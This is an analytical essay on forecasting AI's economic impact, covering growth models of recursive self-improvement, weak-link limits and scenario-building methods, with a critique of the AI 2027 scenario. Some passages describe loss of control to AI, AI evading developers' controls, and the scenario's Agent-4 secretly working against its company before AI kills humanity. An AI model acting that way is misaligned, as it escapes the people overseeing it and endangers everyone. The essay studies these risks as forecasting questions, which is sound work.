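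Reliability matters as much as task length. If a job has ten steps and an AI system gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it completes the job without an error only 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). The firm then still needs its worker, because someone has to check every step.

Naam calculated 80 percent horizons from the work that AI companies give their own models and, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by about a year and a half. That delay is short compared with the one for electricity.

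OpenAI's figures suggest that the gap is widening at high reliability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks the company's agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each pair of figures gives a 50 percent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 130 in October, a doubling every five months. The 80 percent horizon barely changes, from about 13 minutes to 16. This calculation is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and employees may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. But it suggests that forecasters who extend the 50 percent trend will disagree about AI at work with those who extend the 80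 percent trend, even when both use the same company's records.

Greater use of AI has not produced an equal rise in results, even inside AI companies, where law and habit do little to limit its use. At OpenAI, agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher every day, eleven times as much as before. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team for three months to keep the agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that the agents raise output by about two thirds (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). At Anthropic, employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but the company's capability index was rising only about twice as fast as before. METR's highly uncertain estimate attributed some 80 percent of that acceleration to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose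 analysis Naam cites, found that higher spending and other inputs could explain much of it.

The sales of AI companies are an equally imperfect guide to national output. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. If another firm paid that much and produced nothing extra, the AI company's contribution to GDP would rise, the customer's would fall by the same amount, and the total would not change. GDP rises only when customers produce more with AI, or when the workers and equipment it frees produce something else. Growing revenue shows that customers expect AI to be worth its price. But a forecaster who extends the revenue trend is forecasting spending on AI, which could rise many times over before growth in output per person departs from its 2 percent trend.

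## Feedback and lock-in: when change does not reverse

American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s and fell back about a decade later, so forecasters who expected a return to the old rate were eventually right. Henderson claimed that some technological changes never reverse. Economists have modeled such changes, and the conditions in their models can help assess whether AI could cause one.

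### Arthur's urn

The economist Brian Arthur, who studied how technologies compete, used one of the simplest of these models in the 1980s. An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. Each ball stands for a user and each colour for a technology. The added ball represents increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive to the next user as more people use it, because more people make software for it and know how to repair it.

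The first draw moves the share of red balls from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles down, but with this starting urn every final share is equally likely. If the first three draws are red, the urn holds four red balls and one white, and the best forecast of the final share of red is 80 percent.

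In many markets the leader attracts more than its proportional share of new users. Suppose that the chance of adding a red ball is

x² ÷ [x² + (1 − x)²]

where x is the present share of red. When x is 50 percent, so is the chance. When x is 60 percent, the chance is 69 percent, so red tends to gain further, and in the end one colour takes almost the whole urn. This version has two stable equilibria, all red and all white, with a tipping point halfway between them. Economists call such a process path dependent, because early events fix which outcome it ends in, and they say that the market has locked in to the winner.

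On the first day, a forecaster can be confident that one colour will dominate but can't tell which. The average outcome, half red and half white, will almost certainly not occur. Two scenarios, each with a probability of one half, would describe this urn better than any single baseline.

Lock-in can be undone at a cost, which rises over time as the market grows. If nine of a market's ten users have chosen red, a rival could bring the market back to the tipping point by paying eight new users to choose white. With 1,000 users and the same shares, the rival would have to pay 800.

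The evidence that markets lock in to bad technologies is mixed. In 1985 the economist Paul David argued that early adoption had locked in the QWERTY keyboard layout even though a better one existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in 1990 that the tests favouring the rival layout were poor. Some lock-ins have also ended when something much better arrived. VHS video tapes beat Betamax in the 1980s, but DVDs later replaced them.

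Arthur's urn model also leaves out growth. An economy could lock in to one company's chips, or one way of building AI models, and still grow by 2 percent a year. A lasting acceleration in growth requires a different feedback, in which technology speeds up the discovery of new technology.

### When ideas speed up the search for ideas

In Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, the discovery of new ideas depends on research effort and on existing ideas. Existing ideas help, as when a better microscope leads to a discovery in biology. But people also find the easy ideas first, so the remaining ones are harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the second effect has been stronger in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress there has required ever more research.

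Growth in such a model settles at

growth of ideas = return to research × growth of research effort

The return to research is the number of times technology doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the return is one half and the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 2 percent a year. If technology grew faster for a while, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than the number of researchers, and growth would fall back toward 2 percent.

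With human researchers, the settled rate therefore depends on how fast their number grows, and in the long run on population. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a related model, where saving more or shifting more resources into research mainly raises the level of output. In that model, feedback can also produce cycles that keep the economy away from its steady path without making it take off. When a large stock of knowledge makes new ideas very hard to find, innovation falls sharply, knowledge declines, and discovery becomes easier again.

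Now let AI do some of the research, so that better technology adds to research effort. Call the return to research k and the growth of human research effort n. Let f be the percentage by which research effort rises when technology improves by 1 percent. If g is the growth of ideas, then

g = k × (n + f × g)

which rearranges to

g = k × n ÷ (1 − k × f)

The table keeps k at one half and n at 4 percent.

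| Feedback from technology to research, f | Strength of the loop, k × f | Growth of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% a year |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 4% a year |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 20% a year |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 40% a year |
| 2.0 or more | 1 or more | No settled rate |

When the loop's strength is below one, AI raises growth to a new constant rate, possibly a very high one, so the economy still has a balanced growth path. When the strength is above one, growth keeps accelerating even if the number of human researchers stays the same. Near this threshold, small errors in measuring f cause very large errors in the forecast.

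The research equation in Korinek and colleagues implies a return to research of about 0.35 (1 ÷ 2.86) for the economy as a whole, so research effort would have to rise by nearly 3 percent for every 1 percent improvement in technology. Estimates of the return in AI software are closer to one, which is why most of the argument is about AI research.

Suppose that AI does all of that research on a fixed number of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so f is one and whether progress accelerates depends only on k. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* states the condition in doublings: progress accelerates if software efficiency doubles more than once each time cumulative research inputs double. In the next table, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a year, and twice as many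 researchers work twice as fast.

| Return to research, k | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With a return of 2, the intervals shrink so fast that software efficiency reaches infinity after about 41 months, much as output does in Roodman's equation for the world economy, so some limit would have to stop the growth before then. With a return of one half, progress slows even though no human researcher is holding it up. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The British mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would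 "unquestionably" set one off.

The assumption that twice as many researchers work twice as fast is also doubtful when there are very many of them. Extra researchers speed up the work only if they can divide it into useful parts, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the standard models ignore this limit, but still treats a technological explosion as probable once machines do the research.

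### Loops through chips and money

Better AI software can help design chips, better chips can run more AI researchers, and a richer economy can pay for more of both. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these feedback loops among research sectors and between research and the economy. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In the simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues use, the loops' strengths add up, so a software loop of 0.7 and economic loops of 0.4 would be enough together, although neither would be on its own.

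Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. This forecast is conditional because the six years begin when software research is fully automated, and the simulation provides no evidence about when that will be.

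Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that the economic loop created by fully automating production, in which machines make more machines, would have a dramatic effect even if AI contributed nothing to research. Suppose $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year without workers, and 6 percent of the machines wear out each year. A country that reinvested half its output would add $20 of machines and lose $6, so its economy would grow by 14 percent a year. If production still needed human workers, diminishing returns would slow this growth.

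In 2025, Ege Erdil and colleagues combined many of these links in one model, GATE. In GATE, larger training runs and better algorithms let AI take over more tasks, which raises output. Investors decide how much output to spend on chips, research and other capital, and face extra costs if they build too quickly. Because they foresee the gains from automation, they invest on a huge scale years in advance. With the model's standard settings, growth becomes explosive.

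Actual investors spend much less on AI than the simulated investors in GATE. They may doubt that more computing power will automate most work, or they may believe it but be unable to raise the money. GATE can't show which explanation is right, because its users have to enter the relation between computing power and automation themselves.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the main case for expecting a slow acceleration. They treat tasks as links in a chain, so that the scarcest ones limit total output. Take an economy with two equally important halves, and let a and b be the amounts of work done in each, both starting at 1. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5,

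output = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ a + 0.5 ÷ b)

Suppose AI multiplies a while b stays at 1. The last column shows the result if the elasticity were one, so that the abundant half could replace the scarce half more easily.

| Increase in half of the tasks | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100-fold | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 times | 1,000 times |

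When tasks are poor substitutes, making half of them nearly free only doubles output. If all the workers from that half can move to the other half, the other half's output also doubles, and total output rises at most four-fold. The same arithmetic limits output to about seven times its present level in the model of Korinek and colleagues, where people still do the physical work.

The ceiling on output rises as AI takes over more tasks. If workers can move freely between tasks, output could be 100 times higher once people do only a tenth of the original tasks, and 10,000 times higher once they do a hundredth. Each halving of the human share quadruples the ceiling. If the share halved every year, weak links would do little to prevent explosive growth. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result when automation advances quickly enough.

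Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same task. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes as the machine improves, and at 3 points a year it takes about 23 years for the machine to become half as expensive as the worker. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but their machines had kept improving, 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

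If the same process continues in the model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, and growth speeds up for at least fifty years. If AI follows the historical pattern of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes become infinite in about 2060. Both scenarios include weak links, so the difference between them depends mostly on how fast machines improve and take over tasks.

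Neither date deserves much confidence, because Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary and used ChatGPT's research tool to identify which tasks firms had automated each year, a step they call "heroic". Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version, in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable sometime after 2100.

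Past automation is also evidence for Jones and Tonetti's argument only if AI resembles it. A combine harvester replaces people who thresh grain, but it can't do the farm's accounts. An AI system that could learn any task would remove many weak links at once. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, doubts that this will happen quickly. Computers can invert matrices (solve large sets of equations) very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

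AI research also has weak links. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The slower of the two to improve limits the pace of research. Large numbers of AI systems end up waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks if only efficiency improves, while companies have to spread the same computing power over more tasks if only capability does.

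Tadepalli's central estimates of the return are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An explosion requires both to exceed one, but their uncertainty ranges (0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency) extend below one. An explosion occurs in 49 percent of all the simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

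The 49 percent figure probably leaves out some important obstacles. Tadepalli counts the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they need for experiments or training new models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists slow growth in computing power and training data among the factors that could limit software progress.

### How strong the loop is now

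Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback loop with the data available in 2026. In a note for METR (2026), two of them explain that they want to know whether the growth of AI capabilities will speed up further. A forecaster who extends the time horizon trend also needs to know this.

They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. It requires

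return to research × extra research per capability point × 6.5 > 1

Capability points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.69). Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about one. Each new point must therefore make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

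Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09). The researchers think the staff probably overestimated. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ten-fold gain over those 16 points.

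At 9 percent, the strength of the loop is about 0.6 (1 × 0.09 × 6.5). Under the formula for settled growth, algorithms would improve about 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback, but the pace would then stop rising. A company could therefore double its rate of progress with AI while staying well below the threshold. Anthropic's capability index has recently risen 1.9 times as fast as before, which a loop of this strength could explain.

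The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates in their review of the evidence. The table applies their condition to three of them, with research effort still tripling each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per capability point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
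| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the ten-fold estimate is right, AI research may already have crossed the threshold. But for a given gain in efficiency, faster growth in research effort implies a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms only tripled in efficiency despite that extra effort, the return would be lower than one.

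Researchers also disagree about what to count as effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which implies acceleration. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If those experiments contributed much of the progress, counting only researchers overstates their contribution, and automating their work would speed up research less than Forethought expects.

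The recent figure may also be higher than the 9 percent average. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. According to their summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project, its 2025 models chose better than the humans half the time, and a 2026 model did so 64 percent of the time. None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improved.

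Even above the threshold, acceleration might be brief. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. AI may also improve mainly at tasks that a computer can check, such as coding and mathematics, and remain much less useful in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Local opposition could also slow AI development. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

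On present evidence, I think a strong loop below the threshold is more likely than one above it, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. Companies could reduce that uncertainty by publishing how much computing power they use to train each new model and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI researchers.

### Outcomes that the data cannot contain

An acceleration could fade, and a rival could break a lock-in, but nobody could reverse human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Anthropic acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might raise the risk of humans losing control. Cunningham and colleagues add that sudden progress would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

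A data series can be misleading about an event it has never contained. Economists call this a peso problem, after the Mexican peso, which the government held at 12.5 to the dollar from 1954 to 1976. Anyone who estimated the risk of devaluation from the exchange rate alone during those years would have found none. Investors still demanded higher interest on peso deposits because they feared a devaluation, and for years they seemed to be wrong. In 1976 the peso lost more than a third of its value.

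A long record without a catastrophe puts some limit on a constant risk. If a catastrophe had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, the chance of getting through 150 years without one would be 5 percent. At 1 percent a year it would be 22 percent, and at 0.1 percent it would be 86 percent. The record is therefore evidence against a constant risk of several percent a year, but we can't use it to distinguish a risk of 0.1 percent from zero.

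Even that limit doesn't apply to AI. Systems able to take control from people did not exist during those 150 years, so we can't infer from surviving that period how dangerous such systems would be. The record is also biased by survival, because if humanity had died out in 1950, nobody would be here to add the event to the data. Investors in the peso could look at devaluations in other countries, but we have no comparable record of human extinctions.

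Growth could look normal until a catastrophe. If two economies both grow by 2 percent a year, but one has a 1 percent yearly risk of a disaster that would end it, their output figures will be identical until the disaster happens. After thirty years, there is still a 74 percent chance that it hasn't. Growth might even be unusually fast, as in one ending of the scenario *AI 2027*, where the economy booms before AI systems kill humanity.

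Loss of control might not appear in GDP figures afterwards either, because AI systems that ran factories for their own purposes could add a great deal to GDP. If humans went extinct, GDP per person would be undefined, because the population would be zero. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a human-extinction path in a chart of possible GDP per person up to 2050, beside the historical trend. That path comes from a written scenario, so the historical data on the chart are not evidence for or against it.

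A catastrophe could also happen before any economic transformation. Jones argues that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they delay its benefits, because damage to one link can stop the whole chain. If AI became superhuman only at software engineering, people would still do most of the economy's tasks and growth might stay near 2 percent, but someone could use that AI to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Forecasters therefore can't infer low risk from slow growth. To estimate the risk, they need evidence about the steps that could lead to disaster, such as whether AI systems evade their developers' controls and how well laboratories and banks could withstand an attack.

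## How transformative scenarios are built

A forecaster can describe how an event might come about even when past data contain no example from which to estimate its probability. People have built scenarios this way since the 1950s, and most now follow roughly the same steps. They choose a question and a date, list the forces that could change the answer, and separate what is already determined from what is uncertain. They then combine the uncertainties, discard any combinations that contain contradictions, describe how each remaining scenario could come about, and list signposts that would show which one is unfolding.

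### The steps, applied to AI in 2030

A useful question starts from a decision. For example, a labour ministry deciding how much to spend on retraining office workers might ask how AI will have changed office work by the end of 2030. "What is the future of AI?" would be too broad, because almost anything could be relevant to the answer.

The forces that could change the answer include the supply of chips and electricity, spending on research, regulation, wages, public opinion and the age of the workforce. Some things are largely settled and belong in every scenario. For example, nearly everyone who will be of working age in 2030 has already been born, and developers can't recall the models they have released for anyone to download. The ministry then picks the uncertainties that matter most to its question, which here are how fast AI's capabilities improve and how fast firms adopt it.

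Scenario builders usually stop at two uncertainties because the number of possible worlds grows quickly. If each uncertainty has two values, two uncertainties give four worlds, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. Larger sets are manageable only if a consistency check removes most of the worlds. The check compares pairs of values, so five uncertainties with three values each give 243 worlds but only 90 pairs to compare. For example, a ban on large training runs is hard to combine with record growth in computing power for training, and ruling out that pair removes 27 worlds.

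The builders then describe how the present turns into each world, including who acts, when and why. If nobody can explain a step, that world probably needs to be revised.

### Four worlds

The ministry needs to put numbers on its two uncertainties. In the slow-progress case, the time horizon doubles only every two years from its present length of about one working week, reaching four weeks by late 2030. In the fast-progress case, it doubles every six months, which is still slower than its recent pace, and reaches 256 weeks, or about five working years, by the same date.

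To estimate the effect on productivity, a slow-progress scenario can use the inputs from Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, in which AI can affect 20 percent of tasks and raises productivity on each by 35 percent. A fast-progress scenario can use those from their extreme scenario, in which the figures are 50 and 123 percent. Their approximate formula then gives the rise in total factor productivity (TFP) by 2030.

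| | Slow adoption: people use AI for 20% of the tasks it can affect | Fast adoption: people use AI for 60% of them |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| **Fast progress** | 4.8% | 14% |

If progress and adoption are both slow, AI in 2030 amounts to better office software. Models still make mistakes on long assignments, some firms let their subscriptions lapse, and investors write off part of their investment in data centres. The ministry can manage with its existing programmes.

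Slow progress with fast adoption changes office work more than one would expect from the productivity figure. Companies rebuild their routines around AI systems that people still have to supervise, and they hire fewer beginners. Retraining works well in this scenario because the systems change slowly enough for courses to keep up.

In a scenario with fast progress and slow adoption, AI can finish projects that would take a person five years, but unemployment looks normal because regulators and insurers keep AI out of most workplaces, or because developers reserve their best models for their own research. Sarma and colleagues note that some forecasters find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress until a company decided to release its models.

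Fast progress with fast adoption resembles Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, in which output rises sharply and so does unemployment among cognitive workers. Retraining helps little if AI learns new tasks faster than people do. The ministry would need to support incomes directly and start early, since Sarma and colleagues estimate that stronger unemployment insurance and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work.

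Most of the public argument about AI concerns only some of these worlds. Sarma and colleagues sort forecasters into three groups. Scaling maximalists expect larger versions of present systems to reach human-level general ability within a few years and to spread rapidly. Economic sceptics accept that progress may be fast but expect slow adoption. Paradigm-shift advocates think AI still needs new ideas, so they expect slower progress. None of these views implies slow progress with fast adoption, although a labour ministry could face that world soonest, because it could arise with only the AI that the next few years seem likely to bring.

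### What the grid leaves out

The speeds of AI progress and adoption probably aren't independent, although a two-by-two grid treats them as if they were. More capable AI could speed up its own adoption, and wider adoption brings in revenue that pays for better models. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and fast adoption has an 80 percent chance if progress is fast but only a 20 percent chance if it is slow. Then the scenario where both are fast and the one where both are slow each have a 40 percent chance, and the two mixed scenarios have a 10 percent chance each. If AI accidents led governments to restrict AI use, fast progress would instead make slow adoption more likely.

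Forecasters disagree about how closely AI progress and adoption are linked. According to Sarma and colleagues, those who expect AI to improve gradually tend to think the two will move together, while those who expect a sudden acceleration think progress inside laboratories could get far ahead of adoption elsewhere.

The grid also shows only the end of 2030. Adoption might rise steadily from 2027, or hardly change until 2029 and then surge. Both paths could end in the same world, but the ministry would have far longer to prepare if adoption rose steadily. The grid also omits a possible war over Taiwan, who owns the most capable AI, and whether AI systems do what their developers intend.

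Signposts can make up for some of this, because they show movement between worlds before 2030. A straight-line trend would put the share of American firms using AI at 34 percent in late 2028, so the ministry might treat a share above 40 percent as a sign of fast adoption and one below 30 percent as a sign of slow adoption. Sarma and colleagues suggest rethinking forecasts of slow progress once AI completes several-week software projects on its own or has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

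Both suggestions have problems. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow from one week to three in about six months, so a ministry that reviewed its plans once a year could miss the signpost. The automated share of research could also rise without progress speeding up, if the extra automation only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Sarma and colleagues advise against tying automatic responses to any threshold. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, but none of these results changed policy dramatically on its own.

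### Five ways to treat the present trend

The main schools of scenario building differ most in what they do with the trend that an economist would use as a baseline.

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener started from a "surprise-free" projection, which continued existing trends and adjusted them for what theory led one to expect. They then described departures from it, such as a more integrated or more disordered world. A surprise-free projection can be more likely than any other single path and still be unlikely. If ten independent surprises each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of none happening is only 35 percent.

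Kahn's colleagues thought extrapolation required judgment. In the Hudson Institute text on method, they argued that the trend should include the rate of innovation, which they thought experts often underestimate because they can't picture techniques nobody has invented yet. They also considered when and why a curve will flatten. They expected growth in world population and output to slow mainly because billions of people would choose smaller families and less work, rather than because of famine or a lack of resources.

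Pierre Wack, a French planner at the oil company Shell, looked for forces that had already made it impossible for the trend to continue. His team's first scenarios, in 1971, varied the obvious uncertainties much as the grid above does. He found them of little use because they only described uncertainties managers already knew about. He then studied the oil exporters one by one. Some had more revenue than they could usefully spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground while demand kept rising. Wack compared such forces to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, which is sure to cause a flood downstream within days. He concluded that a sharp price rise was close to predetermined and expected it by 1975, though the exact date was uncertain.

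To persuade managers who still expected cheap oil, the planners listed what that would require: exceptional new discoveries, exporters willing to use up their reserves quickly, and no unusual jump in demand. They called this the three-miracle scenario. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and by January the posted price of Gulf oil had almost quadrupled.

Wack's test gives a different result for AI. Growth in the United States could stay near 2 percent until 2040 if AI progress stalled, firms took decades to adopt AI, or scarce human tasks held back total output. Any one of these would be enough, and none would be a miracle. Explosive growth needs AI that can do most work, firms that use it, and enough chips and electricity, all at the same time. By this test, the baseline is more plausible for now, but its advantage shrinks with each year that AI capabilities and adoption keep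 growing quickly.

Jim Dator, a political scientist at the University of Hawaii, treated the continuation of a trend as only one of several possible futures. He collected images of the future from many sources in the 1970s and found that nearly all described continued growth, collapse, discipline or transformation. In a disciplined future, a society restrains itself to protect something it values, such as nature or tradition. Dator had groups explore all four with equal seriousness. This helps them avoid overlooking a possibility, such as people deciding to limit AI, which the ministry's grid leaves out. It does not show which future is more likely.

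Three Horizons, a workshop method that Bill Sharpe, Anthony Hodgson and others developed from 2006, assumes that the current trend will fail. The first horizon is the dominant system, which is losing its fit with a changing world, and the third is the system that the participants want. In the second, some innovations prop up the old system while others make room for the new one. Participants also look for small examples of the third horizon that exist today. The method's weakness for forecasting is that it assumes the present system will decline, which may be the point in dispute.

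In backcasting, planners choose an end state, then work backwards to find what would have to be in place at each earlier date. They consider the trend only late in the process. The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in 1982, in work on energy policy. Backcasting can show that a goal is feasible, or that time to reach it is running out, but not that anyone will pursue it.

| Method | Use of the present trend | An AI example |
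|---|---|---|
| Surprise-free projection | Extends it, then adds departures | Growth stays at 2 percent, unless a war cuts off the supply of chips |
| Wack's scenarios | Looks for forces that will break it | Electricity supply can't support another tenfold rise in AI computing |
| Dator's four futures | Treats it as one story in four | Governments agree to cap the size of AI models |
| Three Horizons | Assumes it will decline | Alaska's yearly payments to residents from oil wealth are an early example of income without work |
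| Backcasting | Ignores it at first | If no worker is to lose income to AI in 2035, which laws must pass by 2030? |

### From trend lines to a dated story

The best-known AI scenario, AI 2027, combines several of these methods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. It appeared in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. The group wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process.

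Through the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates straight-line trends in computing power, algorithmic improvements and benchmark scores. The next major event is in March 2027, when OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The supplementary *Timelines Forecast* estimates that date in two ways. One extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons. The other forecasts when AI will master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

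In AI 2027, models reach 80 percent reliability by March 2027 on software tasks that would take a person years. This result depends far more on the assumption that progress speeds up than on the existing trend. In early 2025, the longest tasks the best model could complete that reliably would take a person about 15 minutes. Doubling every four months would have raised that length to 16 hours in two years. Reaching two working years in that time takes 14 doublings instead of six, so each doubling would have to take about 15 percent less time than the last. At that rate, the task length would become infinite less than three months later.

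After March 2027, the story depends on a progress multiplier, which compares the pace of algorithmic research with and without AI. A multiplier of 10 means a company makes ten months of progress in one. For each step between milestones, the group estimated how long people alone would need, then divided by the multiplier. The multiplier is 4 in March 2027, 10 in June, 25 in August and 50 in September. If it stays at 4 until the end of May and at 10 through June and July, the company does in those five months what would take 32 months without AI (3 × 4 + 2 × 10). At a constant multiplier of 4, the same research would take eight months.

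The group allowed for bottlenecks. OpenBrain's 200,000 AI coders match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but they make research only four times as fast because experiments still need chips and each extra coder adds less. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, so making algorithmic progress 10 times as fast makes AI as a whole improve about five times as fast. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, in December 2027. The group thought the changes of that year could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

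The political events in AI 2027 come from about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Hundreds of people took part in the exercises, according to the scenario's list of contributions. In the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. That autumn, researchers find signs that a later model, Agent-4, is working against the company, and someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of officials and executives then has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

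The story splits at this decision. The group first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing, because it seemed most plausible to them. They then asked how people would most likely stay in control from the same starting point, and wrote a second ending in which OpenBrain slows down. This approach is close to backcasting. They do not recommend either path.

| Part of the story | Basis | Measured or judged |
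|---|---|---|
| Computing power and benchmark scores to 2026 | Trend lines | Mostly measured |
| Superhuman coder in March 2027 | METR's trend, an assumed acceleration and estimated gaps | Both |
| Superintelligence in December 2027 | A formula with estimated inputs | Mostly judged |
| Agent-4's goals | One hypothesis about how training shapes a model | Judged |
| The theft, the leak and the committee | Tabletop exercises and expert comments | Judged |

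Kokotajlo's group acknowledges that the basis for its predictions changes. It compares predicting the strategy of superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The group says it chose one concrete story because an abstract claim would have been less useful.

### Criticism and revision

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecast's most likely year can be earlier than its median. Suppose the chance that a superhuman coder first appears is 10 percent before 2027, 15 percent in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 8 percent in 2030, and lower in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, and there is a 75 percent chance that the coder appears after 2027. A story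 can give the event only one date, so it can't show this spread.

The most damaging technical criticism concerned the timelines model. In 2025 an outside critic reviewed its code and objected to the assumed acceleration, for which the evidence was thin. The critic also found that a graph the group had publicised did not show a typical run of the model, and that the model's two methods implied inconsistent dates for the research benchmark. The group accepted the points about the graph and the benchmark, dropped one of its arguments for acceleration, and later replaced the graph.

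A July 2025 revision to the forecasts pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by a year and a half. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version published that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. This corrected one of the story's main mechanisms as well as its date. If early AI systems help research less, the later milestones also take longer to reach.

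Others object that the group relies too much on straight lines. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* replies that a straight line is "a great place for a forecast to start", and that the group does more than extend one. The reply is fair because much of the scenario depends on departures from the line, but those departures are the parts with the least data behind them.

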